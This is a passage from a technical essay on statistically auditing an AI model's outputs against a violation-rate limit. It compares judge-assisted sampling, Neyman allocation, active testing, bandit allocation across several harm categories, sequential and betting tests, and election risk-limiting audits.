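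Their remedy is to mix the selection rule with uniform sampling. The labelling probability becomes (1 − m)πᵢ + m·n/N, and the auditor picks the m between 0 and 1 that minimises the estimated variance, allowing for some error in that estimate. With enough data and a good estimate of m, the mixture is never worse than either method alone and can be much better than both. For example, an equal mixture of uniform sampling and the "mostly flagged" plan in the table would review 138 flagged and 162 unflagged outputs, for a standard error of 0.35 points. This is close to the optimum, whereas the two methods alone have standard errors of 0.80 and, even with the judge's correction, 0.45.

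### When judging also costs money

The pool in the running example already has a judge's grade on every output. An auditor who is still collecting outputs must also decide how many to have the judge grade for each human review. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the answer from the two prices. If every output has the same labelling probability, the best value is

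p = √( (c_g/c_h) × MSE / (Var(y) − MSE) ),

where c_g is the cost of a judge's grade, c_h the cost of a human review, and MSE the judge's mean squared error. If the MSE is about as large as the variance of the labels, or larger, the auditor should ignore the judge and have people review everything the budget allows.

The example's raw flags fail this test, with an MSE of 1.6% against a label variance of 0.8%. If each flag counts as 0.3 and each pass as 0.002, the MSE falls to 0.6% and the judge becomes useful. If a grade costs a thousandth as much as a review, p is about 6%, or 300 reviews for every 5,000 graded outputs. When review probabilities can differ between outputs, the best rule again makes them proportional to the judge's expected error, and sends every output above a certain level of uncertainty to review.

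Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The uncertainty-based rule reached a typical error of 5 points in the win rate with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed. But the expensive rater was itself a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash with ten votes per comparison, so its ratings were unusually easy for the cheap model to match. On a question-answering task with human labels, choosing by uncertainty was little better than choosing at random with the best p. A rule based on the judge's true errors would often have done far better, so the main weakness was in the uncertainty scores.

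Getting started can also use up a small budget. When the experimenters had no similar data set to take the settings from, they had the expensive rater label the first 200 examples, which would be two thirds of the reviews in the running example.

### What active testing has achieved

Active testing means choosing which items to label in order to measure a fixed model's performance, not to train one. It usually draws items one at a time without replacement, so the labelling probabilities change at every step. A standard estimator, LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), gives the m-th of M labelled items the weight

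vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1),

where qₘ is the probability with which the rule picked that item at that step. If all remaining items are equally likely, every weight is 1 and the estimate is a plain average.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation enough to make active testing practical for large models. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the labels, and items are more likely to be selected if these predictions suggest that the tested model will do badly on them. Earlier methods retrained the surrogate after every label. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in its prompt and did not update it afterwards. They tested the method on four text-classification tasks, including hate speech, with up to 400 labels. The squared error was typically 32% lower than with random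 selection, so 300 chosen labels gave about the same error as 440 random ones. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could be used to select test items for a model with 70 billion.

These results are relevant to audits, but they concern estimates of average logarithmic loss, which gives more weight to items that the model gets confidently wrong, whereas a violation rate counts every violation equally. Violations are also much rarer in the running example, at 0.8% of the pool, than hate speech was in the most unbalanced data set, at 11%.

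*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds the judge's correction to LURE. It centres the predicted losses on their pool average, then subtracts a multiple λ of each centred prediction from the corresponding observed loss. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. The method selects items by the expected size of the remainder, because only the remainder still causes sampling error.

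They ran 1,000 trials with 500 labels each on four tabular data sets and two image data sets. Their method had a lower median squared error than random selection, LURE and a surrogate-based estimate in almost all cases. Using the new selection rule with the old estimator, or the new estimator with random selection, lost much of the gain. On both image data sets, random selection beat LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly and the weights magnified its mistakes. They did not test language models.

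The same problem arose with models that write free text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two adaptations of LURE did no better than uniform sampling on four benchmarks. They instead had a surrogate answer each question ten times, sorted the questions into five groups by how much the answers differed in meaning, and divided the labels among them using a version of Neyman allocation. With 70 labels, this cut the squared error by up to 28%, and it saved 22.9% of the labels on average.

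Their version adds 0.75 to every group's estimated standard deviation so that no group gets too few labels. The standard deviation of yes-or-no labels cannot exceed 0.5, so the added constant outweighs it and keeps the allocation close to proportional. That may suit benchmarks on which models often fail. In the running example, it would assign only 9 reviews to flagged outputs and give a standard error of 0.40 points, losing more than half of what Neyman allocation gains over proportional sampling. A much smaller constant would probably work better for auditing rare violations.

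### From the estimate to the verdict

Suppose Neyman allocation gives an estimate of about 0.8%, which happens to be exactly right, and the limit is two thirds of a standard error above it. If the sampling error follows a normal distribution and the auditor starts with a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, there is about a 25% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit. Releasing is right only if that chance is below 1/11, so the verdict is block, even though the estimate is correct and below the limit.

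To release on an estimate of 0.8%, the auditor would need a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points. If the groups are treated as very large, that takes about 1,200 reviews, compared with about 3,400 under uniform sampling. Those 1,200 reviews would include half of all the flagged outputs, and accounting for this lowers the number to about 1,060.

With only 300 reviews, the auditor releases if the estimate is below 0.59% under Neyman allocation, or below 0.32% under uniform sampling. In the running example, this leads to release about 25% of the time with Neyman allocation and about 17% with uniform sampling. Under either plan, the auditor would release a pool exactly at the limit one time in eleven. So the more accurate estimate leads to the right verdict more often here, with no increase in wrong releases at the limit.

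### Why the smallest variance can be best for every loss

This advantage does not depend on the particular costs. Suppose two selection rules give normal, unbiased estimates, X with variance s² and Y with a larger variance t². The auditor knows both variances, and neither depends on the true rate.

An auditor who has X can add independent normal noise Z with mean zero and variance t² − s². The sum of two independent normal variables is normal and their variances add, so X + Z is normal with mean θ and variance t², which is the distribution of Y for every θ. The auditor can therefore imitate any decision rule that uses Y by applying the rule to X + Z. The imitation releases and blocks with the same probabilities as the original rule at every true rate, so it has the same expected loss under every loss function and every prior belief.

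The auditor can also use X without the noise and choose the best verdict rule for it, which is at least as good as any rule that uses X with the noise. So the selection rule with the smallest variance is best for every decision loss. In the running example, the noise that turns a Neyman estimate into a uniform one has a standard deviation of 0.41 points.

The ordering comes from Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). One experiment ranks above another if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's, and this holds exactly when the first is at least as good for every decision problem. Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked, because each can be better for some decisions. Unbiased normal estimates of a single number can always be ranked, because they differ only in variance. If the rate could take just two values, one acceptable and one not, the comparison would depend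 only on the chances of a wrong release and a wrong block. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed this for two-state problems in general.

"At least as good" allows for ties, as when no result from either plan could change the verdict.

### Where the premises fail

The proof assumes that the verdict depends on a single rate. If each kind of forbidden content had its own limit, the allocation that best measures hate speech could be a poor one for medical advice. It also applies only to plans with a fixed budget. An auditor who can stop early wants to reach a verdict quickly, and Neyman allocation can be the wrong split for such a sequential test.

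It also assumes that all the evidence comes from the reviews. If the auditor already knew from earlier models that 30% of flags are correct, all 300 reviews could go to unflagged outputs, which would give a standard error of 0.25 points instead of 0.31. The smallest variance is still the right aim, but it has to be the variance that remains after the auditor combines the reviews with what was already known.

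In the running example, the estimate is far from normally distributed. The 248 unflagged reviews contain no violations in 61% of samples, exactly one in 30%, and two or more in 9%. The estimate therefore clusters around 0.6%, 1.0% and 1.4%, and is seldom close to the true 0.8%.

The variance is also unknown, and the sample can give a very misleading estimate of it. Suppose the reviewers find 16 violations among the 52 flagged outputs and none among the 248 others. The usual formula then gives zero variance for the unflagged group, and an overall estimate of 0.62% with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. A normal approximation puts the chance of exceeding the limit at about 0.1%, so the auditor confidently releases. But a pool just over the limit, with violations in 0.41% of its unflagged outputs, would produce an unflagged sample with no violations 36% of the time. An exact calculation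 from the same 300 labels, with flat priors on both groups' violation rates, puts the chance of exceeding the limit at about 40%, so the auditor would block.

Uniform sampling has the same weakness. Under the normal approximation, it had a 17% chance of releasing the model. With an exact count and a flat prior, that chance falls to 9%, which is the chance that 300 random reviews find no violations.

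The labels must also be free of error. Berrada and colleagues found that active testing with their larger surrogate did badly in one setting, a data set of film reviews. Of the 45 items on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% had the wrong label, and removing such items solved the problem. A rule that selects surprising outputs will also select mislabeled ones, and the weights may then magnify the label errors. Finally, distribution shift, a difference between the outputs audited and those produced in use, adds an error that more reviews of the same pool cannot reduce.

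### Training a risk score is a different aim

There is no similar argument that selecting outputs to train a per-output risk score also gives the best verdict. A common rule in active learning is to request labels for the outputs the model is least certain about. In the running example, the judge's flags are far less certain than its passes, so under this rule all 300 reviews would go to flagged outputs. Those reviews might teach the judge to tell real violations from false alarms, which would be useful for a filter, but the violation rate among unflagged outputs would remain unknown, leaving the verdict undecided.

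Neyman allocation also favours uncertain outputs, but unlike reviewing the 300 most uncertain, it samples them in proportion to their uncertainty and accounts for the size of each group.

An auditor could still train a surrogate on the chosen labels, use it to predict every output in the pool, and average the predictions. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that this approach sometimes had the lowest error when there were very few labels. However, the surrogate's errors carry over into the estimated rate, and valid confidence intervals require further assumptions. For language models, Berrada and colleagues found the approach clearly worse than LURE on all but one of the data sets they compared, although their surrogate took little compute and was not updated during testing.

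Weighting does not correct for a poor measure of uncertainty. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) estimated a model's performance on medical and science questions. Sampling by the model's raw uncertainty gave about 4.5 times the error of random selection on one medical data set, although it did slightly better than random on another. A modified score that relied less on the model's confidence reduced the error by about 40% on average across three data sets.

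A poor allocation can leave the reviews unable to change the verdict. With 270 reviews of flagged outputs and 30 of the rest, the standard error is 0.80 points. By the normal approximation, even an estimate of zero would leave an 11% chance that the rate exceeds 1%. That is above the 1/11 threshold, so the auditor would block regardless of what the reviewers found.

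## Verdicts that depend on several limits or several options

The argument for minimising variance applies when a single violation rate decides the verdict. But safety policies usually cover several kinds of harm, and an organisation may set a limit for each and block the model if it exceeds any of them. The auditor must then divide the reviews among the kinds of harm.

Suppose an audit covers three categories, A, B and C, with true violation rates of 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.8% and a limit of 1% each. The categories have separate, equally large sets of outputs, and the auditor samples at random within each set. Each review counts towards only one limit, so the auditor must decide how to divide reviews among the categories. If reviewers could check every output against all three policies at once, each review would count towards all three limits and the auditor would have much less to decide. The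 same problem arises when different slices of traffic, such as languages, have separate limits.

### When every category passes

The right verdict here is release, and the auditor gets it wrong if any category's observed rate lands above 1%. Let Δ be a category's distance from its limit, σ² the variance of its labels and w its share of n reviews. If the observed rate is roughly normal, the chance that it lands on the wrong side of the limit shrinks with n approximately as

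exp(−n × w × Δ² / (2σ²)).

As n grows, the category whose chance of error shrinks most slowly accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. Moving reviews to that category helps until all three chances shrink at the same speed. Each category's best share of reviews is therefore proportional to σ²/Δ², its variance divided by its squared distance from the limit. Szechtman and Yücesan (2008), in *A New Perspective on Feasibility Determination*, derived this rule for computer simulations that must meet a performance standard. It is a large-deviation result, meaning it describes how fast a small probability of error vanishes as the sample grows.

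| Category | Rate | Distance from limit | Neyman share | Verdict-driven share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.8 points | 22% | 1% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 34% | 9% |
| C | 0.8% | 0.2 points | 44% | 90% |

Neyman allocation, which gives the most accurate estimate of the average rate, spreads the reviews fairly evenly because the standard deviations differ by a factor of only two. The verdict-driven rule assigns nearly all of them to C because C is four times closer to its limit than A and the formula squares that distance.

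The normal approximation is poor when violations are rare. For yes-or-no labels, Szechtman and Yücesan give an exact version that replaces Δ²/(2σ²) with

L log(L/r) + (1 − L) log((1 − L)/(1 − r)),

where L is the limit and r the rate. This changes the shares to 2.5%, 10.5% and 87%. The normal formula had treated a review of category A as about twice as informative as it is.

More seriously, even the exact version describes only very large samples. The next table gives the chance that all three observed rates are at or below 1%, in which case an auditor who simply compares them with the limit releases the model.

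| Total reviews | Neyman shares | Verdict-driven shares (1%, 9%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 57% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 67% |
| 15,000 | 96.2% | 97.6% |

With 300 reviews, the result depends mostly on whether a single violation puts a category just above or just below 1%. With 3,000, the verdict-driven plan assigns only 42 reviews to category A. There is an 8% chance that they include a violation, and just one would block the model, because one in 42 is an observed rate of 2.4%. Category B has the same problem. With 15,000 reviews, the verdict-driven plan finally does better, reducing wrong blocks from 3.8% to 2.4%.

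Comparing observed rates with the limit also leaves out how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong block, the auditor should release only when the chance that at least one category exceeds its limit is below 1/11. If the auditor holds the earlier Beta(1, 99) belief about each category independently, that chance is still 35% after 100 clean reviews of each category, and no other division of 300 clean reviews lowers it. Release would take 738 clean reviews, 246 per category, compared with 140 for a single limit. Under these beliefs, 300 reviews cannot change the verdict, so they have no value however the auditor divides them.

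Methods that don't use a prior belief have a related difficulty. *Procedures for Feasibility Detection in the Presence of Multiple Constraints* (Batur and Kim, 2005) uses the Bonferroni inequality, under which the chance of at least one mistake is no more than the sum of the separate chances. An auditor who wants at most a 5% chance of a wrong block could therefore allow each of three categories about 1.67%. The limit on wrong releases doesn't need to be divided, because a model with a breach is released only if the breaching category passes its own test. If each category's test would pass a violator at most 5% of the time, a model with a breach in any category is released at most 5% of the time.

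### When one category breaches its limit

Now suppose that category C has a violation rate of 2%. The right verdict is block, and the auditor can establish it from C alone, so reviews of A and B no longer help. A rule designed to place every category on the correct side of its limit would still assign reviews to them. The σ²/Δ² formula would now give 7% of the reviews to A, 47% to B and 46% to C, so more than half would go to categories that do not affect the verdict.

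In *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) studied the mirror image of this problem, whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold, and allowed sampling to continue until the answer was reliable. They proved that it is ideal to sample only the worst option if one breaches, and otherwise to sample all of them in proportions that depend on how hard each is to tell from the threshold. In the example, those proportions are about 4%, 12% and 84%, close to the earlier shares.

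Their bound also implies that any method that is wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rates, needs at least 14,500 reviews on average when the rates are 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.8%. When C's rate is 2%, the bound falls to about 680. Most of that drop comes from C being further from its limit. If C's rate were 1.2%, the bound would be about 14,000, only slightly less than when every category passes.

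If several categories breach their limits, the best way to allocate reviews depends on what the auditor must report. An auditor who only has to report a block can combine evidence from all the breaching categories, and Kaufmann and colleagues designed a stopping rule that does this. But a developer would probably want to know which category failed. *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers* (Degenne and Koolen, 2019) shows that an auditor who must name one should choose a breaching category and stick with it. If two are equally bad, dividing the reviews evenly between them takes about twice as many reviews as concentrating on either.

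The auditor does not always need to look for the worst breach. In *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, Li and Cheung (2026) prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of reviews this problem requires, for any number of breaches. The worst breach takes the fewest reviews to prove once found, but when several categories breach, finding one of the milder breaches may take fewer reviews. This difference matters more in an audit with fifty categories than in one with three.

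### Rules that adapt to the labels

At the start, the auditor does not know whether any category exceeds its limit, and the ideal share of reviews for each category depends on the rates the audit is meant to estimate. Adaptive rules estimate these rates as labels arrive and redirect the remaining reviews.

A thresholding bandit is a problem in which someone samples several options and must say which have averages above a threshold. "Bandit" comes from the slot machines that inspired the theory. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, proposed a simple rule for a fixed budget. After sampling each option once, the rule always samples the one with the smallest value of

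√T × (|observed rate − limit| + ε),

where T is the number of samples from that option so far and ε is a margin within which mistakes do not matter. Options near the threshold or with few samples come first. The rule needs no estimate of the variance and no knowledge of the budget, and each option can have its own threshold.

When violations are rare, a single label can strongly affect which category this rule selects. Suppose ε is zero, each category has had 50 reviews, and the only violation was found in the 50th review of category A. A's observed rate is then 2%, as far from the limit as the 0% observed in the other two. Each further clean review of A moves its rate closer to 1%, and the rule keeps selecting A until it has had about 200 reviews. In an audit of 300 reviews, the rest of the budget would go to A, which is the safest category. The chance of finding at least one violation in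 the first 50 reviews of A is about 10%.

Locatelli and colleagues proved that the rule's probability of error falls as fast as any rule's can, up to a constant factor in the exponent. But for the three categories here, their upper bound on that probability stays above 100% until about 39 million reviews. The bound allows for labels with the largest possible variance, and labels for rare violations vary far less. In their simulations, which used ten options, 500 samples and a threshold of one half, the only rule that did better was one given the problem's difficulty. Those simulations are weak evidence of how the rule would perform with a 1% limit.

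Optimal computing budget allocation comes from simulation research, where each run of a model takes computer time. The original version, designed to find the best of several designs, estimates averages and variances from an initial sample, calculates the ideal shares from them, samples an option that has had less than its share, and recalculates. An auditor could use the σ²/Δ² shares in the same way, but the estimates from the initial sample could be poor. Fifty reviews of category C would contain no violations 67% of the time. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the formula would assign C no further reviews. Szechtman and Yücesan tested an adaptive method on five systems with success rates between 85% and 98%. It reached the ideal shares, but only after 50,000 observations to initialise it.

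A rule that eventually finds the ideal shares may still be unreliable. Li and Wan (2026) prove in *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* that, for yes-or-no labels, any rule whose shares always converge on the ideal ones loses the exponential fall in error that made those shares ideal. A misleading early sample can make the important option look unimportant, and the rule then collects too little evidence to correct the mistake. The proof covers choosing the best option, not comparing options with limits, but the same mechanism would stop further reviews of category C after 50 clean ones.

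They propose reserving part of the budget for equal sampling. This restores the exponential fall, and with three or more options it can do better than equal sampling alone. In the three-category example, dividing half the reviews equally and half by the verdict-driven shares leads to release 80% of the time with 3,000 reviews and 98.3% with 15,000. The 80% is almost as good as the Neyman plan's result, and the 98.3% is better than either plan's in the table. With 300 reviews, the model is released only 37% of the time, because one violation in A or B, or two in C, blocks it.

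The earlier rule that always picks the single most valuable next review is also called the knowledge gradient. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* illustrates how it searches for the best of several options: it samples the most uncertain option if all look equally good, and the one that looks best if all are equally uncertain. When a verdict depends on several limits, the rule correspondingly favors uncertain categories whose results could plausibly change the verdict.

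The *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) reports two guarantees for the knowledge gradient. The method finds the best option as the budget grows to infinity, and its loss compared with the best possible policy is bounded for any finite budget. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) adds a guarantee that assumes samples have diminishing returns. A release audit can violate that assumption badly, as it did in the single-limit example with its long run of worthless reviews. With three limits and the same beliefs, every possible next review again has zero value, so the knowledge gradient cannot choose between A, B and C.

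Murphy sampling, which Kaufmann and colleagues named after Murphy's law, deals most directly with the two cases. At each step, the auditor draws a possible set of rates from the current belief, keeping only draws in which at least one category breaches its limit, and then reviews the category with the highest rate in that draw. If C does breach its limit, it soon has the highest rate in most draws. If no category does, the breach in each draw falls most often in the categories with the weakest evidence that they are within their limits. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that each category's share of the reviews converges to the ideal in both cases, while two simpler rules each succeeded in only one.

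The experiments used normally distributed measurements, with averages that were easier to tell apart from the thresholds than 0.8% is from 1%. When there was a breach, Murphy sampling did better than a rule that always samples the most suspicious option, and it did about as well when there was none. But the proof concerns audits that can continue as long as necessary.

For a fixed budget, Jourdan and Réda (2023), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*, propose a rule that switches between two modes. While no observed rate is above the limit, it samples the option with the weakest evidence of being below. Once some rate is above the limit, it samples the option with the strongest evidence of a breach. They prove that the rule detects the absence of a breach more efficiently than equal sampling does. When there is a breach, the rule's guarantee can be worse than equal sampling's,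 although the rule usually did better in their experiments. They warn that committing to the wrong mode too early increases the error, and they leave open whether any rule could have strong guarantees in every case.

### Choosing one of several options

An organisation may need to pick one of several candidate models. Locatelli and colleagues compare thresholds to an exam, which everyone may pass, and the search for the best option to a contest. Li and Wan note that, for two options with normally distributed measurements, the ideal shares of measurements are proportional to the standard deviations. For two models with equally large sets of outputs, this is Neyman allocation, so the split that estimates the difference most accurately also gives the best chance of picking the better model. With three or more options, the two aims again require different allocations, because options that are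 clearly behind need fewer reviews.

*Multi-thresholding Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a combination of the two kinds of problem, in which an option is acceptable only if it clears all of several thresholds. The main term in the number of samples its method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds, so adding thresholds need not require many more samples.

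*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) measures how much targeted selection saves when a team must choose one procedure for a whole batch. One AI model drafts the answers, and the team can either keep them all or release the answers of another model that has checked the drafts. Choosing well requires verified correct answers, called keys, which cost money and stand in for human reviews. The targeted rule finds the procedure that currently looks safest to choose, then buys the key expected to do most to rule out another procedure overtaking it. An audit ends when the chosen procedure would be within one percentage point of the best on that batch whatever the remaining keys showed.

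They tested several selection rules on two sets of stored answers. The first came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Each audit had 700 questions, and four language models took turns as the drafter. The second came from newly generated numerical reports, with 256 in the audit. One small model both drafted and checked these reports, with different instructions for each role.

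| Selection rule | Keys, MMLU (of 700) | Keys, new reports (of 256) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 599.0 | 247.7 |
| Random, starting with items on which answers differ | 250.2 | 159.2 |
| Best fixed order on development data | 239.2 | 159.2 |
| Entropy: reduce uncertainty about which procedure is best | 250.6 | 154.3 |
| Targeted | 222.7 | 157.3 |
| Minimum with hindsight | 145.2 | 118.0 |

The targeted rule used 6.9% fewer keys than the best fixed order on MMLU but only 1.2% fewer on the new reports, where the entropy rule used even fewer. When every procedure gives the same answer to a question, its key cannot affect the choice between them. Simply checking the other questions first accounts for 93% of the targeted rule's saving over random selection on MMLU and 98% on the reports. On MMLU, all the procedures agreed on at least half of the questions in every audit. They agreed on only 92 of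 the 256 reports, so a smaller share could be skipped.

The hindsight minimum suggests room for improvement, but no rule is guaranteed to reach it, because the auditor must search for the decisive keys without knowing the answers. Bui and Mai prove that even for two procedures, the best possible search can need almost twice the minimum. They also found little benefit in a more sophisticated estimate of which keys would matter. Learning that estimate took 300 extra keys on MMLU and saved about two per audit.

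Opening fewer keys did not clearly lead to better choices either. On 1,000 new MMLU questions, the targeted audit's choice scored 2.94 points higher than the choice made by testing each model on its own. Opening every key and ranking the procedures by their final answers did about as well, so the gain came from testing the models in the role they would play. On new numerical reports, the difference was zero, with an interval from −4.6 to +4.5 points.

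Skipping outputs would probably save less in a release audit than on multiple-choice questions, where one answer key scores every procedure. Two models usually write different replies to the same prompt, and each reply needs its own review. Agreement between procedures also shows only how they compare, not how accurate they are. In a third test, on 48 reports about electricity demand in Singapore, Bui and Mai needed only five checks to prove that two procedures were equally accurate. Checking all 48 showed that each had got only eight right.

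## Stopping once the verdict is settled

Bui and Mai's audits ended when no remaining answer key could change the choice. That standard would be impractical in the running example, because the auditor would have to review at least 19,800 of the pool's 20,000 outputs to be certain that it holds at most 200 violations. An auditor who accepts a small chance of error can often stop much sooner. How much sooner depends mainly on how far the violation rate is from the limit.

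The table shows the fewest random reviews, on average, that any method needs to tell a given rate from a 1% limit while being wrong at most 5% of the time in either direction.

| True violation rate | Least average number of reviews |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 390 |
| 0.2% | 550 |
| 0.5% | 1,700 |
| 0.8% | 12,200 |
| 2% | 680 |
| 5% | 64 |
| 10% | 18 |

Blocking a model with a 5% violation rate may take only 64 reviews, whereas estimating that rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300. But the auditor does not know the rate in advance and so cannot choose the right sample size. Instead, the auditor can look at the labels as they arrive and stop when they are clear enough to decide between release and block.

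### Why repeated looks inflate the error

An ordinary test fixes the sample size in advance. With a 1% limit and a 5% error level, the auditor could review 299 outputs and release the model if none violates, because a model exactly at the limit would show no violations in a sample of that size 5% of the time.

Suppose one of the 299 does violate. The auditor might continue to 473 reviews, where a model passes the same kind of test with at most one violation, then to 628, where it passes with at most two, and then to 773, where it passes with at most three. Each test alone is wrong at most 5% of the time, but a model exactly at the limit now has several chances to pass. Its chance of release is 7.6% by the 473rd review, 9.3% by the 628th and 10.7% by the 773rd. If the auditor could keep reviewing outputs and repeating the test indefinitely, the chance would approach 100%.

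*Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) warns of the same problem in election audits that enlarge their samples in steps. Auditors must either use a test designed for repeated looks at the data or make the error level stricter at each step.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald published such a test in 1945. His sequential probability ratio test compares two exact violation rates, for example 0.2% and 1%. After each review, the auditor divides the probability of all the labels so far under the lower rate by their probability under the higher one. A clean output multiplies this ratio by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and a violation multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. The auditor releases the model if the ratio reaches 20, blocks it if the ratio falls to 1/20, and otherwise continues. These boundaries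 keep the probability of each kind of error at or below 5%.

Release takes 373 reviews if none finds a violation, and each violation adds about 200. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer reviews on average when the true violation rate is one of the two being compared.

The guarantees also hold for rates above 1% or below 0.2%, but not for rates in between. The model in the running example has a rate of 0.8% and should be released, but its labels fit a rate of 1% better than one of 0.2%, so this test would usually block it. Testing 0.8% against 1% would fix that, but would take at least 12,200 reviews on average.

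### Testing by betting

A more flexible method treats the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the violation rate is at or above the limit. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each review, they choose a stake λ between 0 and about 1.01, and the label then changes the wealth to

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λ(0.01 − yₙ)),

where yₙ is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean output. If the true rate is 1% or more, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make money. A large gain is therefore evidence that the rate is below the limit.

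Under Ville's inequality, published in 1939, the wealth has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ if the rate is at or above the limit. Take δ as 5%, so that 1/δ is 20. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, a gambler who quit at 20 would end with more than the starting wealth of 1 on average, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse. An auditor who releases only when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a wrong release, however often they look at the labels. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid because it holds whenever the auditor chooses to stop.

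With λ = 0.81, the wealth is exactly Wald's ratio for 0.2% against 1%. The following run has one violation.

| After review | Labels since the previous row | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 clean | 2.24 |
| 101 | 1 violation | 0.45 |
| 300 | 199 clean | 2.22 |
| 574 | 274 clean | 20.1, release |

A smaller stake of 0.5 would need 601 clean reviews, but a violation would cancel the gain from only about 137 of them. The largest stake needs just 299, but a single violation reduces the wealth to zero and makes release impossible. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) describes the same trade-off in elections, where a setting that lets each ballot shift the evidence more can end an audit early or, with unlucky draws, make the auditors read every ballot.

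To block, the auditor needs a second wealth, built by betting that the rate is above the limit, with y − 0.01 in place of 0.01 − y. With a stake of 4.04, each violation multiplies this wealth by 5 and each clean output multiplies it by 0.96, so two violations in the first seven reviews are enough to block. The auditor can run both bets on the same labels and act on whichever wealth reaches 20 first. The chance of a wrong release is then at most 5%, as is the chance of a wrong block.

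The bets can also use a judge's grades. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, replace each label with a prediction-powered estimate that combines it with the judge's grades. They divide the wealth among versions of the bet that rely on the judge to different degrees, and shift it towards those that have earned most. In a simulation with a true rate of 10% and a limit of 12%, the weight on the judge's grades settled at about 0.9 when the judge was right 99% of the time, 0.5 when it was right 90% of the time, and zero at 70%. They prove that, for sufficiently strict error levels, the method needs no more human labels on average than betting without the judge.

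The gain is limited when violations are rare. In the running example, this method would need roughly 2,800 reviews even with a perfect judge, compared with almost 14,000 without a judge. The auditor cannot assume the judge is perfect, so the possibility of a large error still limits the stake.

### Election audits

Election auditors have the most practical experience of checking an outcome without measuring everything behind it. After officials announce a winner from a machine count, auditors check whether a full hand count would produce the same winner. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen ballots until they either have strong evidence that the announced winner is right or have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that they stop before a full count when the announced winner is wrong.

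*The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) points out that an audit that always counts every ballot meets any risk limit. The aim is therefore to meet the limit with few ballots when the outcome is right. A risk-limiting audit also cannot replace a right outcome with a wrong one, because only a full hand count can change the result.

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) reports the first four such audits, which took place in 2008. Earlier methods set the sample size so that the sample would probably contain at least one error if the outcome was wrong. Hall and colleagues objected that people and machines almost always read a few hand-marked ballots differently, so one error is weak evidence of a wrong outcome. They instead tested whether a wrong outcome would probably have produced more errors than the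 auditors found. A safety audit that allows a violation rate above zero needs the same approach, since a model well within a 1% limit will still produce some violations.

The number of ballots auditors must check depends largely on the margin, which is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots. There are two main ways to audit individual ballots. In ballot polling, auditors read random ballots to see whether the votes support the announced winner. In ballot comparison, they check the machine's record of each selected ballot against the paper. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026), the number of ballots grows with 1/margin² for polling and with 1/margin for comparison, so halving the margin quadruples the number for polling but only doubles it for comparison. At a 1% margin and a 5%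 risk limit, comparison takes about 1,200 ballots.

Comparing the machine's record of each sampled ballot with the paper requires checking fewer ballots than tallying the sampled votes, because the differences between machine and paper are nearly all zero, while votes vary from ballot to ballot even when the machine has made no mistakes. In a release audit, this would mean checking the judge's labels against the reviewers'. That works well if the judge is rarely wrong and its own count is already under the limit. In the running example, the judge flags 2% of outputs, which is over the limit, so its count implies a block and the auditor has no pass to confirm.

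BRAVO, a ballot-polling method, is a form of Wald's test that treats a tie as the wrong outcome to rule out, because a tie is the hardest wrong outcome to tell from a real win. In a release audit, the equivalent is a violation rate exactly at the limit. *RiLACS* (2021) uses betting for ballot polling and stops significantly earlier than the older polling methods when auditors set the stakes from the reported vote totals.

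### Sampling by the largest possible error

Some voting systems report totals only for batches of ballots, and a large batch can contain more errors than a small one. Auditors can therefore draw each batch with probability proportional to the largest error it could contain. They divide the error they find by that maximum, which gives a number no greater than 1. The average of these numbers over many draws, multiplied by the sum of the maximum errors for all batches, estimates the total error. Financial auditors similarly select accounts in proportion to their reported dollar value.

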